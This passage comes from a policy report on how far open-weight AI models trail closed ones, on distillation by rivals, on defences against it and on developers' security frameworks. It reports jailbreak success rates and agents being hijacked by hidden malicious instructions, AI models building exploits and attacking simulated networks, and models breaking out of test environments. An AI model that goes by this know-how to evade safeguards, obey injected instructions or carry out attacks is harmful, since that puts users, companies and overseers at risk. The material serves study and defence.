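Governments have made their own comparisons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills.

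Among private researchers, Barry used Epoch's approach to measure the gap in hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and yaroslavvb (2026) used a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. *How far behind are open models* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see.

| Source | Open model or period | Skills | Lag in months |
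|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 3.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
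| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Several | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Several | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone range from 3.4 months to nearly seven, so the choice of test matters greatly. There is also no clear trend. AISI measured a hacking lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, which suggests that the gap had narrowed somewhat by June 2026. But Epoch's general lag grew slightly over a similar period, and Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 is no shorter than AISI's for GLM-5.2.

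The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American, so these lags are also rough estimates of the gap between the two countries. The open-closed divide doesn't match the national one exactly, because Alibaba offers some models only through its API, and OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models. SCSP estimated the national gap by eye from an Epoch chart at about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 after DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, US congressman Ro Khanna (2026) described Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind".

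### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

SCSP also gives ECI scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. These figures can't be checked against Epoch's published comparison, which ends on 28 May, before either model came out. They are believable, since the highest closed score in Epoch's data was 159.35, for GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and a rise of about four points by June would be quick but not extraordinary. But Epoch re-estimates all the scores as new results come in, so a figure from October may not be exactly comparable with one from May.

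Kimi K3 was about three to four and a half months behind closed models when Moonshot launched it on 16 July, if SCSP's score of 158 is right. The first closed model to reach 158 was GPT-5.5, on 23 April, 84 days before K3's launch. SCSP's figure is rounded, so K3's real score could be as low as 157.5. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that on 5 March, 133 days before K3's launch. K3 did not match Fable 5, which Anthropic had released five weeks before K3 and which scored five points higher.

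That is how long Moonshot took to match an earlier leader. Matching Fable 5 could take more or less time, and these two scores aren't enough to tell which. The Artificial Analysis index has the same limitation. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already scored 60. AISI likewise warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability seen in two closed models from April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

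### Catching up without copying

Developers can catch up quickly without distillation, though people often treat a short lag as evidence of it. Companies publish methods, as DeepSeek did in detail for R1, and researchers who change jobs take their experience with them. Knowing that something can be done also helps. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, rivals could spend heavily on long reasoning with much less fear of wasting money.

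American developers overtake one another quickly too. By Epoch's figures, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 after a little over three months, GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro 23 days later, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed GPT-5.2 eight weeks after that. Google had little need to train on OpenAI's answers to do this. A lead of a few months can therefore disappear through ordinary research, though the comparison is imperfect because these companies have far more computing power than their Chinese competitors.

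The timing of changes in the gap between American and Chinese models suggests that distillation was not the main cause. SCSP's estimate of the gap fell from 26 points to 3 before February 2025, while US agencies say the distillation campaigns described in the previous section began in late 2024. The gap then widened during 2025, when several campaigns were allegedly under way. This is weak evidence, because SCSP's values are approximate and American developers may have sped up in 2025. Chinese developers could also have trained on smaller collections of ChatGPT's answers before 2024. SCSP itself cautions that the narrowing of the gap does not establish what caused it.

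Developers' own explanations also leave open whether distillation helped open-weight models catch up. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes the improvement to post-training, the later stages that teach a model particular skills. If so, a bigger base model was not the cause, but post-training is also when a developer would use a closed model's answers.

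Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the causes:

- Someone could run the costly experiment described earlier, training a leading model with and without the closed model's answers.
- Developers could open their training records to an auditor, who could count the examples that came from closed models.
- Researchers could compare skills that closed developers sell with skills that they keep to themselves. If followers matched both equally fast, distillation could not be the main reason.
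- Closed developers could cut off the distillers' access and see whether their progress slowed.

Mythos Preview came close to providing the third kind. Anthropic kept it off general sale because it could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that by September GLM-5.3 could do this too. Z.ai can hardly have distilled Mythos Preview, which it could not buy, but US agencies accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump and went on general sale in April.

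### The delays of autumn 2026

The fourth test, an imperfect one, came in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

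But on 19 November, a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, but the person said the rule could delay the release to early 2027 or later. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said its major releases, usually six months apart, could come a year or more apart if it lost all its overseas computing.

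Only part of this is relevant to distillation. The Moonshot forecast is about computing and had not yet come true. The Z.ai delay is better evidence, because the company was probably already behind schedule when the rule took effect, though it might have started losing access to chips earlier. The model is also very large, with about 3 trillion parameters, and large models are often late. An anonymous insider may prefer to blame American companies for a delay that had more ordinary causes.

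Z.ai had also kept improving its models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to Z.ai, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

Comparing which companies slowed down, and in which areas, would be more informative. If the safeguards caused the delays, developers that had relied on closed models' answers should slow down most, especially in coding and agent work. If the chip rule caused them, developers that rented computing abroad should slow down whether or not they had used distillation. ByteDance, which reportedly bans distillation, would be a useful case, but by late November too little time had passed to compare results.

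Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the leaders as before. If a developer is always four months behind on release day, its lag grows until the next release and averages four months plus half the interval between releases. The average is seven months with a release every six months, and ten with a release every year. Another open developer could shorten the lag of open-weight models overall by releasing a good model in the meantime.

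### New tasks and long attacks

Open-weight models appear closest to the leading closed models on well-known benchmarks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and three closed models on several of these benchmarks and on PortBench, which it wrote and kept private. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
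| School mathematics competition (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

Every model solves nearly all of the mathematics test, so it can't be used to tell them apart. GLM-5.2 was about six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, but 36 points behind on PortBench. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

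Z.ai might have tuned the model for public tests, or the public tests might be easier. GLM-5.2 did badly on ExploitBench, which is public, so difficulty must be part of the explanation. Interconnects AI lists two other unusual tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, on which open models are very far behind. It adds that open models handle long inputs less well, and that users have to restart agents built on them more often.

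Open-weight models also have a harder time catching up on long tasks. AISI tests hacking agents on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers that an agent attacks in 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked a specific hacking skill or lost track of the task.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) repeated the test with Kimi K3, which reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve, while the best models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

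Averages can make a trailing model look safer than it is, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A real company might notice the failed attempts and block the attacker, but the simulated network has no active defenders.

Repeated attempts can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a considerably weaker attacker.

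A single release can also close much of a gap. GLM-5.3 came out a month after Kimi K3 and was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result the firm had seen from an open model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

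Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a more practical test of GLM-5.3, on the web browser Firefox. Developers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

### Followers' safeguards

Open-weight models that catch up usually have weaker safeguards. CAISI first examined DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found them behind American models in both security and performance. When tested with a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

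The results for GLM-5.2 the following summer were more mixed. It refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it was acting as an agent. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attacking the simulated network.

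Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests, using simple techniques that all failed against Claude. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI and AISI had found similar weaknesses in earlier Chinese models. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

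Better refusals would help mainly against casual misuse, because a determined attacker can train them away. CAISI therefore treats its results as a minimum for what a misuser could get out of a model. Less information may also be made public in future, since Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its findings on Chinese models' propaganda.

### The time that a recall buys

These lags give a rough value for L in the earlier calculation, the number of months after a recall before others reach the same skill. Suppose an open model would match a closed one six months after the closed model's release. Withdrawing the closed model after three days, as happened to Fable 5, would keep the skill from the public for almost six months. If the developer took four months to discover the danger, a recall would keep the skill from the public for two months. After six months, a recall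 would no longer keep it from the public.

The real L could be longer if distillation explains part of the observed lag and closed developers stop it. It could be shorter for an easy attack that a somewhat weaker model can carry out. A general index is therefore a poor guide to any one danger, and a developer deciding on a recall should test the open models on the specific skill that worries it.

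A lead of a few months can still help defenders. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Between those dates, the public had no open model known to build exploits as well as GLM-5.3. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model from everyone in April, the partners would have lost their head start, and attackers would not have been delayed any longer because they did not have the model.

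## Tests of defences against distillation

A developer that wants to gain more time from a recall can try to limit what imitators learn from its model beforehand. It can screen accounts, reveal less in each answer, word answers so that they are less useful for training, or mark them so that it can later recognise a model trained on them. Tests published in 2026 suggest that such measures make imitation slower and more expensive. The measures that most hinder a competent imitator also tend to make the product worse for honest customers.

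### Screening accounts

A developer can look at what an account asks for, who pays for it, which network it connects from and how its use changes over time. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that transfer stations can disguise most of this. They cannot hide the prompts, because the model needs them to answer.

By February 2026 Anthropic had built classifiers to detect distillation in its API traffic and tools to detect groups of accounts acting together. It also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had most often used these routes to set up false accounts. Honest students and small companies therefore face stricter checks too. Anthropic's regional limits exclude everyone in China, whatever they want Claude for.

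No controlled test of these measures appears to be public, so the best evidence is what distillers did after a ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Few people could type that many, but an honest company's software could easily send them. Transfer stations also plan for bans. CNAS found that one of them, CloseAI, lists "ban cost" among its operating expenses.

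Limiting who can use a model may work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected organisations. The drawback is that no one else can use them.

A developer can also withhold its model's answers on a single subject. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards reportedly frustrated a rival that wanted to improve its own model's hacking skills. But this gives only partial protection. In Anthropic's research, distilled models could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the training exchanges contained little about either.

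A single company often sees too little of a distillation campaign to recognise it. A distiller can split its queries to GPT-5.5 among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so each company sees only part of the traffic. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer. According to CNAS, companies also hesitate to warn one another because they are unsure of their obligations under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of customers' communications.

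CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes of suspicious prompts, which are short codes computed from the text. Matching hashes would show that the same campaign was targeting more than one company, without revealing the prompts. The hashes would have to tolerate small changes in wording, since changing a single letter completely changes an ordinary hash.

### Revealing less in each answer

Few commercial models still provide token probabilities, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*. Carlini and colleagues had used these probabilities to recover a model's last layer. Most customers lose nothing without them, though some had used them to judge a model's confidence in its answers. Imitators can still train on text alone, but the probabilities gave them richer training data.

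Developers also hide reasoning traces, which are particularly effective for training student models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary of the trace along with the final answer. Summaries make it harder for customers to check how the model reached its answer, but they can also keep the model from revealing passwords it memorised in training.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of altering a model's answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 10,000 prompts, and Jiang trained a smaller Qwen student on each altered set of answers. Removing the reasoning from the answers cut the student's score on competition maths problems from 67.8% to 31.4%. It did not harm the student's programming, probably because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem.

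Training on bare answers itself causes part of the fall in maths performance, and an imitator's maker could avoid that part by leaving those examples out.

The other changes did little. A student trained on heavily paraphrased answers scored 69.4% in maths, slightly more than one trained on unaltered answers. Replacing 30% of the answers with deliberately wrong ones lowered the student's conversation rating from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but barely affected its maths or programming. No developer could sell a service that deliberately gave wrong answers that often. Jiang's imitator also did not try to get round the defences, and one that did would probably have done better.

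Summarising a model's reasoning traces protects it less than removing them completely. Javaheri and colleagues trained small student models on only the summaries and answers that customers receive from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, then gave them reinforcement learning on maths problems. They ended up about as good as students trained on the full hidden traces. In a similar test with an open-weight teacher, the student trained on summaries was behind until the reinforcement learning, and then caught up. Earlier studies had stopped before reinforcement learning, which made the defence look stronger than it was.

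These students had at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them only on maths. A large agent might gain less from summaries. But the use of reinforcement learning is realistic, since any company trying to build a leading model would use it anyway.

Some distillers have also obtained the hidden traces themselves. Anthropic describes a company that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different approach. The vast majority failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Developers can fix such weaknesses, and Google had fixed one by the time Javaheri and colleagues ran their tests. But they cannot fix the problem with summaries this way, because imitators can learn from any summary that explains the reasoning to customers.

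### Antidistillation sampling

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tried to make the traces bad training material. Their method changes how the teacher picks each token, with the aim of making students that train on the text worse at a chosen task. It also aims to keep the text likely under the teacher's original probabilities, so that customers still get good answers.

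The developer does not know what model an imitator will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. It measures the proxy's loss on the task, where a higher loss means worse performance. For each token the teacher might write next, the developer estimates Δ, the change in this loss if the proxy took a small training step on that token. A positive Δ means training on the token would make the proxy worse at the task.

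Computing Δ separately for tens of thousands of possible tokens would take far too long. Savani and colleagues therefore keep a second copy of the proxy, with its weights moved a small distance ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Then, for every token at once,

Δ ≈ (ln of the token's probability in the worsened copy − ln of its probability in the original proxy) / ε

So the tokens that would do most harm are those that the worsened copy favours more than the original does. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

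e^(ln(p)/T + λΔ)

where p is the teacher's own probability for the token, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher behaves normally. The table gives an invented example with T = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| Token | Teacher's probability | Δ | Probability with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −1 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The teacher now prefers B, which it had thought half as likely as A, because B would harm the proxy.

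Savani and colleagues tested this on school arithmetic and competition maths, using a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The defence worked even though the proxy and student came from different model families. At one setting, the teacher still got 70% of the problems right, while students trained on its traces did worse than they would have without that training. Adding enough randomness to make the traces equally useless reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

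That was a proof of concept, with students that trained on whatever they received. *The Distillation Game* compared such passive students with adaptive ones, whose training responds to the defence. It also introduced a cheaper defence called product of experts, which gives each token a probability proportional to

p^(1−γ) × s^γ

where s is the proxy's probability for the token and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the proxy cannot choose between them. With γ = 0.65, the defended teacher gives them 68% and 32%. This defence protects the teacher's skill by making its answers more like those of a weaker model.

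| Test | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

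On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only about five, roughly as much as the teacher's. A developer would need nearly three times as much computing, and its own model would get worse by about as much as an adaptive imitator's. The traces also became harder to follow, though less so with product of experts.

Libon and colleagues found that how well the defence works depends heavily on how many requests an imitator can make. With twice as many requests as questions, student models recovered almost completely from the three weakest of five settings. At stronger settings the teacher makes more mistakes, so honest customers have to repeat their questions more often. An imitator that repeated its questions no more than these customers did also recovered almost everything. An optional feature of some APIs weakened the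 defence further, and Anthropic has removed that feature from its recent models.

Reinforcement learning also reduced the protection. Javaheri and colleagues tested settings that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. After reinforcement learning, students of the first two teachers were about as good as students of an undefended one. Only the third setting did lasting harm to students, but it made the teacher too inaccurate to sell.

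Researchers have proposed other ways to spoil traces. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) alters their style. This protection survived a program that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs, but a large language model can rewrite text much more thoroughly. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* edits traces after the teacher has written them. In one test, students did even worse when their training emphasised the most informative steps, so adapting to the defence does not always help an imitator. However, *The Distillation Game* found that this sort of editing could badly damage the traces for human readers.

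### Watermarks in students

A watermark may help a developer show that a student model was trained on its model's outputs, though it does not prevent the training. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at each position, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers notice little or nothing, but someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting how often the favoured tokens appear.

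*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, a 2024 paper by Tom Sander and colleagues, showed that student models trained on such text pick up a faint version of the same preference. With access to a student's weights, the researchers could detect this preference with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

The method works because even a tiny preference becomes detectable in enough text. Suppose an ordinary model picks the favoured half 50% of the time and a student picks it 51% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, that difference is indistinguishable from chance. If each token counts as an independent trial, the difference over 100,000 tokens is about six standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in a billion tries.

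Later researchers have put watermarks into reasoning traces, and a version of the trace rewriting described above does this. Watermarks harm honest customers much less than spoiled answers do. Their main weakness is fragility. Javaheri and colleagues point out that rephrasing text often removes subtle patterns in it.

Even a clear watermark would not show how the student model's maker got the text. A student could pick up a watermark from web pages, which is how DeepSeek explained the OpenAI answers in V3's training data, so the developer would also need its account records. Watermarks are least useful against hidden imitators, such as a model that an army keeps on its own computers.

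### Altered answers for suspected distillers

A developer may accept a larger drop in answer quality if only suspected distillers receive the worse answers. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses" to accounts they suspect of distillation. They also advised companies to share their findings and watch for warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

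SecureWorld reports that the suggested changes include shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, and variations in style. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. They make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, who should know when a company has changed what they receive.

Anthropic had already said in February that it was developing ways to make its answers less useful for distillation without harming legitimate customers. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code showing that Claude Code could secretly add descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions, which they class as a defence against distillation.

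Giving suspected distillers worse answers will also affect some innocent customers. Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 50,000 innocent customers, so about 69% of the accounts receiving worse answers would be innocent. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent accounts, nearly 10,000 of them would still receive worse answers, or 31% of all those flagged.

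A customer whose account is banned by mistake knows it and can complain, but one who secretly gets shallower reasoning will probably blame the model, or fail to notice and act on a worse answer. A hospital or an engineering firm might do harm that way while paying full price. Researchers who send thousands of similar questions to test a model also look much like distillers. If the company has not recognised them as researchers, they may be given the shallower reasoning too and publish results that don't describe the model other customers use.

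Secrecy may not work for long. According to the advisory, Chinese developers have built systems that check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A distiller with such a system could well notice the change before an honest customer did.

Of the suggested changes, using a different correct route or a new style would do little harm to an innocent customer, but Jiang's experiments suggest that paraphrasing does little to hinder a student model either. Shallower reasoning should protect better against distillation but do more harm to innocent customers. Asking a suspicious account to prove its identity before sending more requests seems a fairer first step, although it would warn a distiller and delay honest customers.

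### What a useful answer gives away

Almost all these defences face the same difficulty because an answer good enough to help a customer is usually good enough to train a student model. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the steps, but a distiller can ask for the same proof, and Javaheri and colleagues note that leaving out steps would hurt both. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists several ways to collect training data from a model and says that each also has harmless uses. For example, a teacher might ask a model to grade essays and explain the marks, while a distiller could use the same explanations to train a model.

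The legal research group LawAI likewise observes that mass distillers still receive the same kind of output a legitimate user could get. Hidden traces and token probabilities are exceptions, so developers can withhold them without making the product useless, but they cannot withhold the finished program or completed task that the customer is paying for.

Defences can still make imitation harder and more expensive. If they had forced DeepSeek to send twice as many requests, it would have paid at most about $56,000 more, on the earlier estimate. The larger obstacles are that more requests give the developer more chances to notice, and that replacing banned accounts takes time.

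Even a partial defence can make a recall more valuable. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of theft or leakage and an eight-month lead, reducing the share of a skill that imitators have from 60% to 40% would raise the value of a recall from 2.9 months to 4.3. Delaying distillation is especially useful just after a release, when a developer is still discovering what its model can do. The developer could give well-verified customers access a few weeks before everyone else. If it withdrew the model during those weeks, distillers would have far fewer answers to train on.

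### Long agent tasks

Defenders have a better chance of preventing distillation of agent skills than of maths skills. At 100 questions a day, one account could collect 1,000 maths examples, as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used, in ten days. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary use would not stop it. Training a model to do long computer tasks appears to take many more examples, and each example takes many requests. Collecting 100,000 tasks of 50 requests each would take 5 million requests, or about 1,700 accounts each sending 100 requests a day for a month.

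Javaheri and colleagues recommend looking for batches of related requests, because a single request reveals little. They think existing systems of this kind mostly recognise a campaign after it has happened. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but MiniMax had already collected millions of answers. A system that could link accounts within hours would protect agent skills much better, without the developer having to make anybody's answers worse.

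However, the requests may not look related. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. Because real people wrote these requests, they would have had little of the repetition that makes large sets of invented requests easier to spot. An imitator with a popular chatbot can collect long, varied tasks this way, while one without customers has to invent tasks or buy other people's conversations.

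## What rules require, and what they can undo

No public rule requires developers to reach a particular level on RAND's scale. The main laws on advanced AI require large companies to publish a plan for protecting their weights and to follow it, but the companies decide most of what the plan says. After a model has been copied without permission, courts and governments can fine, sanction or jail the people responsible, but they can rarely get rid of the copy. That makes it more important to find out beforehand how much harm a copy could do.

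### Developers' own frameworks

A safety framework sets out a developer's plans for stronger protections for models that reach certain abilities, called capability thresholds. The table covers the security provisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

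| Developer | Threshold | Security tied to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's own ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic | Replacing the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
| Anthropic | Automating AI research | Ambitious security research and close monitoring of internal work; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
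| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology, hacking or AI research | A list of required security practices |
| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in the same areas | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified strong enough controls |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Roughly SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Greatly accelerating AI research | Roughly SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Automating AI research | Roughly SL4 |

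OpenAI's list of security measures for High models includes layered defences, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. The list doesn't specify which attackers these measures should stop, so a company could follow every item and still not know whether it would keep out a foreign intelligence service. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels, which do specify attackers, but asks only for SL2 where the danger is a biological weapon.

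Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two purposes for the standard, to make catastrophic misuse harder and to protect the weights from theft. The new restrictions on use covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not hacking. The security measures were not designed to stop theft by the most capable states or, after the amendment described earlier, by any sophisticated insiders.

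Anthropic explained that amendment in its policy's changelog. On weapons, it mainly feared that many people would get a model without safeguards, and it thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument works if a theft stays private. But if one of those employees posted the files, as the employee of Mistral's customer did with miqu, many people would have a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not patch their copies as it would patch a jailbreak.

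Anthropic's early standard for less dangerous models, ASL-2, included a promise to protect them against distillation. The company removed the promise in October 2024 because no model under that standard had reached a harmful threshold. The current policy mentions distillation only in the changelog entry about that removal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced this with the split, described earlier, between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong protections and it has not yet matched them. In a close race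 against careless rivals, it would "strongly consider" a pause but has not committed to one.

In return, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes these reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still prefers honesty about a company's limits to promises the company would not keep.

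### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, including stronger encryption and protection of the weights, while other work continued.

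By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Without a person guiding each step, it had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to selected testers.

Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule is debatable. The framework calls for a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened these protections, and held back its largest training run until 28 August, but it never stopped work on the model entirely. A possible defence is that OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating only after the new requirements were in place.

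The larger gap is that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) does not include theft of the weights among the ways such a model could cause severe harm. It names two, misuse by a malicious user and the model acting without authorisation. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the previous model, but a thief could remove those refusals and would escape the monitoring.

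OpenAI is now revising the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release. The post is mostly about models that break out of their test environments, but some of its measures, such as cutting research machines off from the internet and reducing permanent access rights, should also hinder thieves.

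### Public rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security rules apply to the most capable models. A signatory must state which attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. It must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. The measures include encryption and a register of every device that stores the weights.

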